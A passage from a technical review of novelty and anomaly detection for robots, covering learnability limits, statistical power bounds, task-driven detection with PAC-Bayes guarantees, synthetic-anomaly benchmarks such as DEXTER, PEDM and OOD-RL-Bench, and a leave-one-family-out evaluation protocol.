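In the example of the ten-band sensor, the normal readings are the same whichever fault comes later. The algorithm must therefore choose its detector without any information about which band to flag, and a million more normal readings would not provide that information.

Fang and colleagues show that even when normal and novel inputs don't overlap, detection can remain unlearnable for classes of detectors with limited flexibility, which generally include neural networks of a fixed size. It becomes learnable if the number of possible inputs is also finite and the class contains practically every possible detector. An algorithm can then, in effect, memorise the normal inputs and flag the rest. Digital sensors do have a finite number of possible inputs, but a greyscale image of 64 by 64 pixels with 256 brightness levels has $256^{4096}$ possible values, so this result has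 little practical use.

*A Closer Look at the Learnability of Out-of-Distribution (OOD) Detection* (2025) shows that several of the negative results become positive if one learning rate doesn't have to hold for all distributions. But the number of recordings needed can then depend on the unknown distributions, so developers can't know it in advance.

An older result from statistics puts numbers on the trade-off. A goodness-of-fit test checks whether data come from a stated distribution, which is close to what a novelty detector does. Janssen (2000), in *Global Power Functions of Goodness of Fit Tests*, considers normal data with Gaussian noise and disturbances that shift the mean. Take a set of mutually perpendicular directions in which the mean could shift. For each direction $i$, let $g_i$ be the largest change in the alarm rate that a shift of size up to $K$ can cause. If the false alarm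 rate is $\alpha$, every test satisfies

$$\sum_i g_i^2 \le \alpha(1-\alpha)\left(e^{K^2}-1\right)$$

A test therefore has a limited amount of detection to spread over the directions. Imagine a robot with 100 sensors, each with independent noise, and a fault that shifts one sensor by two standard deviations. With 5% false alarms, the squared increases in alarm rate, summed over the sensors, can total at most about 2.55. Catching the fault at least half the time on a given sensor means raising the alarm rate by at least 0.45, which adds at least $0.45^2 \approx 0.20$ to the total. No detector can do this for more than 12 of the 100 sensors. If the engineers knew which sensor would fail and in which direction, they could build a test that caught the fault 64% of the time.

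This limit matters mainly for small disturbances. A detector that raises an alarm when the highest of the 100 readings passes a threshold, again with 5% false alarms, would catch an upward shift of two standard deviations only about 14% of the time, but a shift of four about 77% of the time, whichever sensor failed. Averaging several readings would make a given fault easier to catch, but the same limits would then apply to smaller faults. Janssen advises choosing a test based on which departures matter most. Janssen's follow-up paper, *Which power of goodness of fit tests can really be expected* (2003), shows that no adaptive test, one that adjusts itself to the data, is best overall.

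### Are real disturbances easier?

A robotics engineer could reasonably object that the theorems allow for absurd conditions. A real fault won't rearrange the readings so as to preserve every score. Real disturbances come from wear, weather, software errors, careless people and the like. They obey physics and often affect several sensors at once, so they are a small, structured subset of the conditions the theorems cover. A detector could fail on most mathematically possible novelties and still catch nearly all the ones that occur in a warehouse.

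This objection is correct, though limited, and the theorists largely accept it. Fang and colleagues note that some conditions behind their impossibility results may not hold in practice, and Zhang and colleagues want researchers to specify which novelties they care about. None of the theorems shows that a particular robot detector is bad.

But the claim that real disturbances fall outside a detector's acceptance region is an empirical assumption. A disturbance's structure helps only if the detector's score responds to it, and the assumption can be false even for ordinary faults such as a frozen camera or slow sensor drift. Haider and colleagues' detector did little better than chance on slow drift.

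If a detector catches several held-out families of disturbance, which had no influence on its design, that is some evidence that its score responds to real disturbances more generally. The evidence is stronger the more closely the tested families resemble the ones that the robot encounters later.

### Raising an alarm only when the task suffers

Another option is to narrow the set of novelties enough to make a guarantee possible. In *Task-Driven Detection of Distribution Shifts with Statistical Guarantees for Robot Learning*, Farid, Veer and colleagues (2021) count new conditions as novel only if they raise the policy's expected cost. The cost measures how badly a run went on a scale from 0 to 1, and in their grasping task it is 0 for a successful grasp and 1 for a failure. This definition also excludes the harmless novelties that Römer and colleagues complained about.

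The researchers choose a probability distribution over policies before seeing any training data, then adjust it to favour policies that do well in the training environments. They draw one policy from the adjusted distribution. A theorem from PAC-Bayes theory, a branch of learning theory, gives an upper bound $\bar{c}$ on this policy's expected cost that holds with probability at least $1-\delta$. The bound is the average training cost plus a penalty that grows with the size of the adjustment and shrinks with the number of training environments.

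The robot then performs $n$ runs in the new conditions. If $\hat{c}$ is their average cost, the detector raises an alarm when

$$\hat{c} - \sqrt{\frac{\ln(1/\delta')}{2n}} > \bar{c}$$

The square root allows for bad luck in a small number of runs. If the expected cost has not risen, the probability of a false alarm is at most $\delta + \delta'$. The guarantee assumes that the robot can measure its cost after each run and that all $n$ runs come from the same distribution of environments.

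In simulation, Farid and colleagues trained an arm to grasp 500 different mugs and obtained a bound of 0.1 with $\delta = 0.01$. With $\delta' = 0.04$, the false alarm rate is at most 5%. For ten runs the square root is about 0.40, so the average cost has to exceed 0.50 to trigger the alarm. That takes at least six failures, even though the policy should fail no more than about one time in ten under normal conditions.

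The detector can also report that the expected cost has not risen, using a similar rule with a lower bound on the training cost. When neither rule applies, it reports "unknown". The paper's guaranteed false negative rate counts only the cases where the detector wrongly reports that conditions are normal. An "unknown" never counts as a miss, so a detector that always reported "unknown" would have false positive and false negative rates of zero. The guarantee therefore doesn't imply any particular detection rate.

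For large rises in cost, however, one can calculate a detection rate with Hoeffding's inequality, which the researchers also used for their guarantee. If a new condition makes the arm fail half the time, the detector would raise an alarm with a probability above 99% over 50 independent runs. This holds whether the cause is a slippery mug, a frozen camera or something nobody has imagined, because the calculation uses only the failure rate. But the arm would have to fail about 25 times to get this guarantee.

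The tests show that the method can work with fewer runs when the change is severe. When Farid and colleagues replaced the mugs with bowls, the detector raised an alarm after four bowls in simulation and three on a real arm. They also trained a small drone to fly between obstacles using depth images, and blew air at it with a fan. The detector raised an alarm at the highest wind speed, about 5 metres per second, even though the wind did not appear in the depth images.

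In another simulated test, the researchers changed the number of obstacles in a way that barely affected the drone's expected performance. Their detectors flagged 0.1% of the sets of ten runs, while two standard detectors based on the policy network's confidence in its outputs flagged 100% and 98.6%. The gap is partly due to different definitions of novelty, since a conventional detector is supposed to flag any change in the obstacles. But someone who cares only about performance would find those alarms a nuisance.

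Some harmful changes still went undetected. When the researchers put the real obstacles closer together and flew the drone ten times, neither of their detectors raised an alarm. The estimated lower bound on the rise in cost was −0.11, and an alarm required a positive value. In simulation, too, the usual result was "unknown" when the cost had changed only slightly.

The method also gives no warning before the first high-cost run, so it is poorly suited to rare catastrophes. If a fault causes one fatal collision in a thousand runs and is otherwise harmless, it barely changes the average cost. Harm that the cost function leaves out, such as scratching the mugs, isn't counted.

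Farid and colleagues suggest using predicted costs in future work, so that the robot would not have to fail first. But the predictions have to come from the robot's observations, so if its camera froze on an image of an ordinary workbench, the predicted cost could be ordinary too.

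## Tests with synthetic anomalies

Most published tests of robot novelty detectors use synthetic anomalies, which are disturbances that software adds to a recording or a simulation. These tests are cheap and don't damage the robot, and the tester knows the exact time step at which each anomaly begins. But the results depend heavily on how the tester injects the anomalies, how large they are and which families the tester thought to include.

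### Editing a recording or disturbing a live run

A tester can record an undisturbed run and edit it afterwards, for example by adding noise to the stored joint angles. Alternatively, the tester can disturb the simulation while the policy is running, so that the policy reacts to the fault.

The two methods can produce very different data. Suppose a policy holds a joint at 0 degrees by closing half the gap between the sensor reading and the target at each step, and the sensor starts to read two degrees too high. In an edited recording, every reading becomes 2. In a live run, the policy moves the joint to correct the false error, so the readings are 2, 1, 0.5, 0.25 and soon look normal, while the real joint settles two degrees below its target. A detector that flags any reading above 1.5 degrees would catch every disturbed step in the edited recording but only the first in the live run.

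Editing a recording doesn't work for faults in actions or dynamics, so the tester has to run the policy again with the fault in place. If the tester simulates a jammed motor by overwriting the recorded commands, the recording still shows an arm that moved. If the tester freezes the recorded joint angle instead, the later commands are still based on observations of a moving arm. With a jammed joint, the policy might have pushed harder or compensated with other joints. Either edit produces combinations of states and actions that no jammed robot would produce, and a dynamics model might flag them for the wrong reason.

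The advantage of editing is that the disturbed recording differs from the clean one only in the injected fault, so any difference in a detector's score must come from the fault. In a live run, the robot soon ends up somewhere it would not otherwise have been, and the detector may respond to the new place instead. In their benchmark, Mittag and colleagues edit recordings for sensor faults and run the simulation live for action and dynamics faults. They pair each live run with an undisturbed one that starts from the same random seed. Danesh and Fern inject even their sensor faults live, which is more realistic because a real policy acts on the faulty readings.

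### What the early benchmarks contained

Researchers published three early benchmarks for this problem between 2021 and 2023. *Benchmark for Out-of-Distribution Detection in Deep Reinforcement Learning* (Mohammed and Valdenegro-Toro, 2021) introduced the smallest.

| Benchmark | Simulated tasks | Disturbances |
|---|---|---|
| Mohammed and Valdenegro-Toro | Balancing a pole on a cart (Cartpole), a pendulum, the video game Pong | Changed gravity in the first two, corrupted images in Pong |
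| Danesh and Fern | Seven, including Cartpole, a moon lander and walking robots | Sensor noise, shutdown, miscalibration and drift; wind from either side; changed gravity; changed body parts or engine power |
| Haider and colleagues | Cartpole, a running robot, and two arms that reach for a target (Reacher) or push an object (Pusher) | Scaled, noisy or offset actions; changed body mass; an outside force |

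Danesh and Fern left out disturbances that made the robot fall or crash soon after they began, because such failures are trivial to detect and an alarm is most useful before them. Dynamics faults were much harder to detect than sensor faults. Averaged over four prediction models, the AUROC on the seven tasks ranged from 0.92 to 0.96 for sensor faults and from 0.77 to 0.83 for dynamics faults.

The best settings also depended on the perturbation family. Predicting 10 or 20 steps ahead instead of one made slow sensor drift much easier to detect, because the error had time to build up, but it made a sensor shutdown harder to detect. A developer who tested only shutdowns would have picked one-step prediction, the worst setting for drift.

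Most of the disturbances in the table either affect each time step independently, as random noise does, or stay constant once they begin, as a change in gravity does. Drift is the main exception, and Haider and colleagues' detector scored only 0.57 on it in Cartpole, an early sign that disturbances with a pattern over time might be hard to detect.

### A missing family

Nasvytis and colleagues built their tests around this gap. They point out that a smudge on a camera lens causes a long run of similar errors, not a fresh random error in each image. To imitate this, they used noise with a memory:

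$$Y_t = \phi\, Y_{t-1} + \varepsilon_t$$

Here $Y_t$ is the noise at step $t$, $\varepsilon_t$ is a fresh random part, and $\phi$ determines how much of the previous noise carries over. The noise is uncorrelated when $\phi = 0$ and drifts slowly up and down when $\phi = 0.95$, their example value. They also tested a two-step version, in which $Y_t$ depends on $Y_{t-2}$ instead of $Y_{t-1}$.

The researchers trained the policy with uncorrelated noise, which the normal data also contained. At a random moment in each test run, the noise became correlated, but its overall size stayed the same. With $\phi = 0.95$, this requires shrinking the fresh part of the noise at each step to about 31% of its former standard deviation. The detector therefore had to rely on the pattern of the noise to notice the change.

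The tests come in three forms. In ARTS, the observation contains only a single stream of noise. ARNO adds noise to the robot's observations, creating a sensory anomaly. ARNS adds noise to the underlying state before each transition, creating a dynamics anomaly. ARNO and ARNS were tested at three noise levels, which lowered the reward of a policy trained with that noise by about 1%, 25% and 50%.

Nasvytis and colleagues compared their detector, DEXTER, with the leading detector at the time, Haider and colleagues' probabilistic ensemble dynamics model (PEDM). PEDM compares each new state with the best of 1,000 predictions. DEXTER takes the last 10 readings of each state variable and computes several hundred statistics from them, such as the median, the number of peaks and the correlation between successive readings. It then scores the result with an isolation forest, a set of random decision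 trees that split the data repeatedly. An unusual point tends to end up alone after only a few splits.

The table gives the average AUROC in each group of tests, with the range in brackets.

| Test | PEDM | DEXTER |
|---|---|---|
| ARTS | 0.51 (0.50–0.51) | 0.86 (0.83–0.89) |
| ARNO | 0.59 (0.50–0.87) | 0.83 (0.60–0.99) |
| ARNS | 0.57 (0.50–0.66) | 0.70 (0.51–0.88) |
| Standard anomalies, Cartpole, severe | 0.96 (0.90–1.00) | 0.62 (0.55–0.71) |
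| Standard anomalies, Reacher, severe | 0.89 (0.56–0.99) | 0.68 (0.62–0.73) |

The standard anomalies are those of Haider and colleagues. PEDM was nearly perfect on the severe ones in Cartpole but no better than guessing on ARTS. Both detectors used an alarm rule that adds up scores over time, and their alarm times showed the same reversal. On severe Cartpole anomalies, PEDM took 1 to 3 steps to raise an alarm and DEXTER took at least 50. On ARTS, DEXTER took 20 to 28 steps, while PEDM averaged 200, the value assigned to a run with no alarm.

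PEDM's failure on ARTS follows from how it works. In the normal data, no reading helps to predict the next one, so a well-trained model draws its 1,000 predictions from the noise distribution. The score then depends only on how large the next reading is. Correlated noise contains large and small readings in the same proportions as the normal data, so the distribution of scores doesn't change and the AUROC has to be 0.5. Zhang and colleagues proved that any score must have a blind spot of this kind. ARTS bears little resemblance to a robot task, but PEDM also did poorly in most of the ARNO and ARNS tests.

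The severe Cartpole results alone make PEDM look close to perfect. The mix of tests also determines which detector looks better overall. In a weighted average of the severe Cartpole and ARTS results, PEDM is ahead when ARTS makes up less than about 49% of the test, and DEXTER is ahead above that.

Nasvytis and colleagues report whichever is larger, the AUROC or one minus the AUROC, which makes all these numbers harder to interpret. A detector with a true AUROC of 0.2, whose score usually falls when something goes wrong, would appear in the table as 0.8. Such a score is useful in principle, but an alarm that sounds when the score is high would go off less often during the fault than before it.

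### When one team writes the test and the remedy

The team that designed the correlated-noise tests also designed DEXTER, which computes the correlation between successive readings as one of its statistics. Although DEXTER was not trained on the tests, its design therefore already included a statistic relevant to them. Nasvytis and colleagues say that they wanted to design a detector without any particular anomaly in mind, and they took the statistics from a general-purpose software library instead of picking them by hand. That is a reasonable defence, although they presumably knew that the library measured correlation when they chose it.

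This objection does not apply to PEDM's results, because its developers finished the detector before these tests existed. Its low scores are good evidence that it has a serious blind spot and that the earlier benchmarks did not reveal it. But they are weak evidence of how often PEDM would fail on new families in general, because Nasvytis and colleagues predicted from theory that it would miss correlated noise and then built a test to confirm this.

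The standard anomalies are a fairer test of DEXTER because Haider and colleagues designed them without it in mind. DEXTER scored between 0.55 and 0.73 on the severe versions, well below PEDM's scores on most of them. Nasvytis and colleagues suggest combining the two detectors. This would probably catch more anomalies, but each detector adds its own false alarms, so the combined system would need higher thresholds.

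### Two statistics instead of hundreds

Aljaafari, Torr and colleagues (2025), in *DEEDEE*, tested whether a detector needs so many statistics. DEXTER computes 794 for each window of readings, and their detector, DEEDEE, computes two. One is the mean of the last 10 readings. The other measures how similar the latest reading $x_{10}$ is to the nine before it:

$$k = s \cdot \exp\left(-\frac{1}{\ell^2}\sum_{i=1}^{9}(x_{10}-x_i)^2\right)$$

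The constants $s$ and $\ell$ set the scale and the sensitivity. An isolation forest then scores the two numbers, as in DEXTER. Training took about 2 seconds, compared with 4 minutes for PEDM and 20 minutes for DEXTER.

On the ARNO tests, DEEDEE beat DEXTER in six of 12 cases and tied in one. The paper says that DEEDEE also beat PEDM in all 12 ARNO cases, but its own table shows PEDM ahead in one of them, by 0.87 to 0.82. On ARNS, DEEDEE beat DEXTER in 10 of 12 cases. Its results on the severe standard anomalies were weaker. In Reacher, DEEDEE scored between 0.65 and 0.72, while PEDM scored at least 0.95 on four of the five.

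Both of DEEDEE's statistics measure correlation indirectly. This explains how it detects correlated noise without an explicit measure of correlation, which Aljaafari and colleagues find intriguing. If two readings have the same variance $\sigma^2$ and a correlation of $\rho$, their expected squared difference is $2\sigma^2(1-\rho)$. For neighbouring readings with $\rho = 0.95$, that is 5% of its value for uncorrelated noise, so the similarity score rises. The mean also varies more. Uncorrelated errors largely cancel out over 10 readings, so their mean has a standard deviation of about $0.32\sigma$. Correlated errors mostly have the same sign, so with $\phi = 0.95$ the standard deviation is about $0.92\sigma$.

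DEEDEE's success therefore shows that two simple statistics work on this family, for reasons one can calculate, but not that they can detect most kinds of anomaly. Aljaafari and colleagues could also consult the published tests when they designed DEEDEE, and one of the team had worked on DEXTER. They tuned $\ell$ on a separate set of 100 runs. If those runs contained anomalies, the anomalies directly influenced DEEDEE's design.

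### Nine faults on a moon lander

In *OOD-RL-Bench*, published in July 2026, Mittag and colleagues tested more broadly, running eight detectors against nine kinds of fault on a simulated moon lander. The lander has eight state variables (position, speed, tilt, rotation and whether each leg touches the ground) and can fire one of three engines or none. The researchers fitted each detector on 30 normal runs and tested it on 20 disturbed runs per fault. Runs lasted up to 500 steps, and faults began at step 166.

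For each fault, the table gives the AUROC of the best detector and the number of steps from the start of the fault to that detector's first alarm. The first five faults are edits to recordings and the last four are live. A run without an alarm counts as 334 steps.

| Fault | Best detector | AUROC | Steps to alarm |
|---|---|---|---|
| Gaussian noise on the sensors | Time-series features | 0.999 | 0.1 |
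| Readings randomly set to zero | Time-series features | 0.998 | 0.9 |
| Readings shuffled in time | Time-series features | 0.999 | 0.0 |
| Sudden shift of all readings | Density estimate | 0.997 | 0.0 |
| Delayed readings | PEDM | 0.697 | 322.8 |
| Stuck engine command | Density estimate | 0.919 | 45.3 |
| Scaled movements | PEDM | 0.927 | 297.3 |
| Gradually growing scale | PEDM | 0.869 | 326.1 |
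| Scaled movements when the main engine fires | PEDM | 0.636 | 334.0 |

The four easiest faults to detect all come from edited recordings, and some are easy almost by construction. The sudden shift moves the readings by up to two standard deviations and also spreads them out, so a detector that estimates how common each state is will respond. Shuffling the readings keeps each value plausible, as the correlated-noise tests of Nasvytis and colleagues do, but a lander moves smoothly and its shuffled readings jump sharply. Both faults change only the order of the readings and could be put in the same family, but one is trivial to detect and PEDM fails completely on the other.

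Delayed readings are the exception among the edited faults because editing them in can make a test too hard rather than too easy. In the recordings, the policy never acts on the late readings, so the lander flies as well as before. A live delay might make it overshoot, which would probably be easier to detect.

The hardest fault enlarges the lander's movements only when the main engine fires. PEDM predicts the next state from the current state and the action, so it has the information needed to detect this fault. It still scored only 0.636 and raised no alarm in any of the 20 runs.

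For the stuck engine command, the best detector uses only states, not actions. The jammed command soon drives the lander into positions it rarely visits, and the detector flags those positions, so Mittag and colleagues warn against reading the result as a diagnosis of the engine fault. This detector would probably miss a jam that kept the lander on a familiar path.

No detector was best on every fault, and the table shows the winner for each fault, chosen after the results were known. A fairer forecast would choose the detector without using results from the fault it is scored on, and the published results also allow this. PEDM had the highest average AUROC, 0.874, but also the slowest alarm, averaging 272 steps. A detector based on time-series features averaged 0.839 and took 49 steps. On scaled movements, the two had similar AUROCs (0.927 for PEDM and 0.899 for the time-series detector),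 but the time-series detector raised its alarm after 27 steps and PEDM after 297. An engineer would probably prefer the time-series detector for that fault if its false alarm rate was tolerable.

### How severity changes the result

The 0.927 for scaled movements applies to one severity. Mittag and colleagues repeated the test with PEDM at five scale factors.

| Scale factor | AUROC | False alarm rate at 95% detection |
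|---|---|---|
| 1.15 | 0.608 | 0.695 |
| 1.30 | 0.714 | 0.564 |
| 1.60 | 0.826 | 0.397 |
| 1.90 | 0.882 | 0.287 |
| 2.20 | 0.927 | 0.170 |

The main results use the most severe setting. The average AUROC over all five settings is 0.79, and in a benchmark that used only the mildest, this fault would look harder to detect than delayed readings. This makes the AUROCs of different families hard to compare, because there is no common scale for severity. For example, there is no natural way to equate a movement that is 2.2 times too large with a reading that is seven steps late. A benchmark could match faults by how much each lowers the policy's reward, roughly as Nasvytis and colleagues did with their noise levels, but this would ignore faults that do no harm at first and a lot later.

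Repeating the test at several severities at least shows where a detector stops working. For scaled movements, the AUROC rises steadily with severity, with no sharp threshold. If a team knows its robot can tolerate movements 30% too large, it might reasonably ignore the first two rows.

### Scores that rise with time

The AUROCs above compare disturbed steps with the same steps of undisturbed runs. The more common method compares steps after the fault with those before it in the same run, which inflates the AUROC of any score that rises with time. One detector measures Lyapunov divergence, or how quickly the lander's path separates from similar recorded paths. Its AUROC fell from 0.901 to 0.539 when Mittag and colleagues switched from the common method to the one used above, while PEDM's fell only from 0.935 to 0.874.

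The Lyapunov detector's anomaly score may rise because landing differs from flying, but other detectors are also affected. On undisturbed runs with the later part labelled as anomalous, the Lyapunov detector reached 0.812, and five others, including PEDM, reached between 0.64 and 0.68. The density detector reached 0.376 because its anomaly score tends to fall over time, so the common method can make it look worse than it is.

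A quick correction is to subtract the excess over 0.5 on undisturbed runs from the raw AUROC. For the Lyapunov detector this gives $0.901 - 0.312 \approx 0.59$, still somewhat above the 0.539 from the direct comparison. The direct comparison is also imperfect in live tests, because a detector can get credit for detecting that a disturbed lander is still in the air at step 300 while its undisturbed twin is on the ground. This seems fair if the fault caused the delay, but it may not show that the detector would detect the fault itself.

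The same artefact could explain some strange results for DEXTER and DEEDEE. Nasvytis and colleagues ran the standard anomalies at a minor and a severe level, and DEXTER did better at the minor level in nine of ten cases. Its ten minor scores all lay between 0.71 and 0.76, for faults as different as a slightly heavier body and a slight push from outside. Nasvytis and colleagues suggest that DEXTER needs time to fill its window of 10 readings. That would explain why it reacts slowly, but not why smaller faults should be easier to detect. DEEDEE scored the same at both levels for four of the five faults in Reacher.

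A score that barely depends on the type or size of the fault may depend on something else, such as the time step. The fault starts at a random moment but always lasts until the end of the run, so later steps are more likely to be anomalous. Reporting the larger of the AUROC and its complement makes this problem worse, because a score that drifts downwards then looks as good as one that drifts upwards. The developers could easily check this conjecture by scoring undisturbed runs in the same way.

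### Scripted mistakes in household tasks

Noise and changed gravity are rather abstract faults for a robot that puts away books and mugs. *RC-NF* (Zhou, Zhu and colleagues, 2026) introduces LIBERO-Anomaly-10, a test built from ten simulated household tasks and three scripted mistakes. In the first, the gripper stays open when it should grasp the object. In the second, the gripper loses all friction while holding the object, which then slips out. In the third, the robot moves a book towards the front, left or right compartment of a desk organiser instead of the back one. The first two mistakes occur in all ten tasks, and the third only in the book task.

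Their detector, also called RC-NF, is trained only on successful demonstrations. It tracks the outlines of the relevant objects in the camera images and estimates how probable their movement is, given the robot's state and its assigned task. Zhou and colleagues compared it with FAIL-Detect, Xu and colleagues' system, and with three commercial vision-language models from 2025, which were given one image per second and rated how abnormal the situation looked. The table gives the AUROCs.

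| Monitor | Open gripper | Slipping object | Wrong compartment | Reported average |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| RC-NF | 0.931 | 0.920 | 0.968 | 0.931 |
| GPT-5 | 0.914 | 0.894 | 0.490 | 0.850 |
| Claude 4.5 | 0.875 | 0.855 | 0.529 | 0.821 |
| Gemini 2.5 Pro | 0.864 | 0.863 | 0.517 | 0.819 |
| FAIL-Detect | 0.788 | 0.667 | 0.656 | 0.718 |

The reported averages match a weighting of 10 to 10 to 3, which counts each wrong compartment as one task. With equal weights for the three mistakes, GPT-5 would average 0.77, and RC-NF's lead over it would grow from 0.08 to 0.17. Neither weighting is wrong, but nobody knows how often a household robot would make each mistake.

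The vision-language models were close to chance at detecting when a book was placed in the wrong compartment, which Zhou and colleagues attribute to weak spatial reasoning. The prompt may also have contributed. The models were instructed to concentrate on how well the robot moved and not on fine visual details of the objects, and a robot can move smoothly while placing a book in the wrong compartment.

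Zhou and colleagues also removed parts of RC-NF one at a time. Without the readings from the robot's joints and gripper, the AUROC for the open gripper fell from 0.931 to 0.633. Without the component that tracks how the objects move relative to one another, the AUROC for the wrong compartment fell to 0.102, so the detector usually rated the mistake as more normal than correct behaviour. The good results on each mistake therefore depend on particular inputs and components. As with DEXTER, the same team chose the inputs, the components and the mistakes, so the results give little indication of how RC-NF would handle a mistake that requires other information to detect, such as putting a cup down on a plastic tray when the cup is too hot.

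A further experiment added correct demonstrations of the other three compartments to the training data, as separate tasks with their own instructions. Moving a book to the left was now a familiar motion, and it was a mistake only when the instruction said "back". RC-NF's score hardly changed, but a version that ignored the instruction fell to about 0.6, and FAIL-Detect fell to about 0.5. Those two had previously detected this mistake mostly because the motion was absent from the training data.

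## Leaving out one perturbation family at a time

In the moon-lander benchmark, the best detector for each fault became clear only after testing. A team that must choose one detector before deployment has no scores from the faults its robot will meet later. A leave-one-factor-out protocol reproduces this situation. Developers withhold one perturbation family, build or choose the detector using the others, test it on the withheld family, and repeat until every family has been withheld once.

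### The procedure

1. List the disturbances, sort them into families and fix their severities. Do this before running any detector, because otherwise the results can influence the sorting.
2. Split the normal runs into three sets: one for fitting the detector, one for setting the threshold and one for measuring false alarms.
3. Withhold one family. Lock away all of its runs at every severity, along with any runs that combine it with another family.
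4. Build the detector from the normal runs. Use the remaining families if the method learns from disturbed data or has settings to choose.
5. Fix the threshold without looking at the withheld family.
6. Run the finished detector once on the withheld family and once on the normal runs reserved for false alarms.
7. Go back to step 3 with the next family, and carry nothing over from the previous round.
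8. Report the result for every family and severity, as well as the average.

Step 4 needs care if the detector learns from disturbed runs. Suppose the developers have to choose how many time steps the detector takes as input. If they compare the options on the families used to train the detector, they will tend to pick the one that suits familiar faults. The nested form of the protocol avoids this by withholding a second family from training and comparing the options on that family.

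Let $m$ be the number of families and $i$ the one reserved for the test. For each candidate setting $\lambda$ and each other family $j$, the developers build a detector without $i$ or $j$ and measure its score $S_j$ on family $j$. They then choose the setting with the best average:

$$\hat{\lambda}_i = \arg\max_{\lambda} \; \frac{1}{m-1} \sum_{j \neq i} S_j(\lambda;\ \text{built without } i \text{ and } j)$$

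Finally, they rebuild the detector using that setting and every family except $i$, then test it on $i$. They can choose a threshold rule the same way.

With nine families and ten candidate settings, this takes $9 \times 8 \times 10 = 720$ trial builds. A detector built without noise and delay can serve both the round that holds out noise and the round that holds out delay, so 360 trial builds are enough, plus nine final builds.

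The nine rounds can produce nine different detectors, and the team will probably deploy a tenth, built with all the families. The results therefore describe the team's method for building detectors more than any particular detector. As in any held-out test, changing the method after seeing the results lets the withheld families influence the design.

### Detectors that learn only from normal data

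When a detector learns only from normal runs, leaving out a family can affect the choice of detector, settings and threshold, but not the training. The lander detectors of Mittag and colleagues all learn this way, and PEDM's threshold also came from normal runs alone. If a team sets the threshold that way and fixes the detector and settings in advance, all nine rounds produce the same detector, and the protocol reproduces the ordinary table of results.

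Most teams do have something left to choose. One of the eight detectors keeps a running sum of how far some error measure $e_t$ exceeds its normal average $\nu$:

$$g_t = \max(0,\; g_{t-1} + e_t - \nu - k)$$

The detector raises an alarm when the running sum $g_t$ exceeds a threshold. The slack $k$, subtracted at each step, keeps ordinary fluctuations from building up. Suppose every fault the developers look at raises the error by 2. A slack of 1 works well, because the sum grows by about 1 per step during a fault and otherwise keeps shrinking back to zero. But if the withheld fault raises the error by only 0.5, the sum still tends to shrink during the fault, and the alarm may never sound. A slack of 0.25 would let the sum grow, but the threshold would have to rise to prevent extra false alarms. The best slack therefore depends on which faults the developers look at.

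The choice between detectors works the same way. Mittag and colleagues did not run a leave-one-factor-out protocol, but their published averages are enough to calculate some of its results. PEDM's AUROC averaged 0.874 over the nine faults. Suppose a team withholds the fault that enlarges the lander's movements only when the main engine fires, on which PEDM scored 0.636. Its mean on the other eight is

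$$\frac{9 \times 0.874 - 0.636}{8} \approx 0.904$$

PEDM has the best mean of any detector, so the team picks it and then gets 0.636 on the withheld fault. The table repeats the calculation for the four faults on which PEDM was the best detector.

| Withheld fault | PEDM's mean AUROC on the other eight (calculated) | PEDM's AUROC on the withheld fault |
|---|---|---|
| Scaled movements when the main engine fires | 0.904 | 0.636 |
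| Delayed readings | 0.896 | 0.697 |
| Gradually growing scale | 0.875 | 0.869 |
| Scaled movements | 0.867 | 0.927 |

The mean score on the other faults is a poor forecast for the engine fault and the delay, but a good one for the growing scale. The team could not have worked out from the eight known scores whether the mean would be a good forecast for the held-out fault.

Averaging over the rounds hides this, so for a detector of this kind the individual rounds are much more informative than their average. If PEDM were selected in every round, its nine withheld scores would average 0.874, the same as its ordinary average, because each fault counts once either way. Picking the best detector for each fault in hindsight gives an average of 0.893, only about 0.02 higher.

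The team's pick also depends on the measure. Selecting for fast alarms instead of AUROC would have favoured the time-series detector over PEDM.

### Thresholds set on known disturbances

Some developers use disturbed runs to set the threshold, for example by lowering it until the detector catches 95% of the known anomalies. The resulting threshold depends on how severe those anomalies are.

Suppose scores on normal data follow a bell curve centred on 0 with a standard deviation of 1. A known family shifts the centre to 4, and a withheld family shifts it to 2.

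| How the developers set the threshold | Threshold | False alarms | Known family caught | Withheld family caught |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| To catch 95% of the known family | 2.36 | 0.9% | 95% | 36% |
| To allow 5% false alarms | 1.64 | 5% | 99% | 64% |

The higher threshold looks excellent on the data the developers have, so they have no obvious reason to lower it. The loss appears only when they test on a family they didn't use to set the threshold. The lower threshold does cause five times as many false alarms. Setting the threshold from normal data lets the developers choose that trade-off deliberately, instead of fixing it by accident as they would with known anomalies.

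### Three ways to divide the disturbances

Three robot papers from 2026 divide their disturbances between development and testing in different ways. In *RoboVAD*, Dura, Balmuş and Ionescu (2026) filmed a robot arm making five types of mistake and kept some types out of the training data. In *Uncertainty Quantification for Flow-Based Generalist Robot Policies*, Römer, Seeliger and colleagues (2026) set their thresholds on undisturbed runs and then tested on several families of disturbance. In *SAFECAST*, Rajaprakash, Prajapati and colleagues (2026) trained on disturbances similar to those expected in deployment.

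Two of the papers use LIBERO-Plus, a set of simulated household tasks with seven perturbation families: camera position, the robot's starting position, instruction wording, lighting, background, sensor noise and object layout.

| | RoboVAD | Flow-policy detector | SAFECAST (simulation) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Disturbances in the training data | Dropped objects and failed grasps, for detectors that learn from mistakes | None | Extra objects and reworded instructions |
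| Data for validation or thresholds | Runs in which the gripper fails to release an object | Successful undisturbed runs | Successful runs, both undisturbed and with the training disturbances |
| Disturbances in the test | Collisions and failed placements, with familiar mistakes for comparison | Six LIBERO-Plus families | LIBERO-Plus |

All three papers evaluate detectors meant to catch failures, so an alarm in a strange but harmless situation counts against the detector. None of the papers leaves out each perturbation family in turn.

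### What training on known failures can cost

Training a detector on examples of failure helps it recognise similar failures, but can also make it miss all others. Suppose a detector receives two independent measurements, each with an average of 0 and a standard deviation of 1 in normal operation. A known fault raises the first measurement's average to 4 and leaves the second measurement unchanged. The best detector for that fault uses only the first measurement, and it catches 99% of cases with a 5% false-alarm rate.

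If a new fault raises only the second measurement to 4, the same detector catches it 5% of the time, the same as its false alarm rate. A detector trained only on normal data could instead measure the distance from the normal average. At the same false alarm rate, it would catch either fault about 96% of the time.

RoboVAD contains a real example of this pattern. A person steered the arm by moving a second arm by hand, so the recordings involve no learned policy. The 1,078 runs contain 1,570 labelled mistakes, some accidental and some deliberate. The training tasks were moving one cube, moving several cubes and stacking cubes. The researchers reserved pouring rice and placing rings on a peg for the test. Any run with a collision or a failed placement went into the test set, even if it also contained a drop.

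Dura and colleagues compared nine detectors, including two of their own. FlowJigsaw-Supervised trained on 307 normal runs and 60 with mistakes. FlowJigsaw-SSL had the same type of network but trained only on the normal runs. It learned to recognise whether a clip was playing backwards, spot artificially disturbed motion and fill in missing patches. The table gives AUROCs for five of the nine detectors, calculated over all video frames together.

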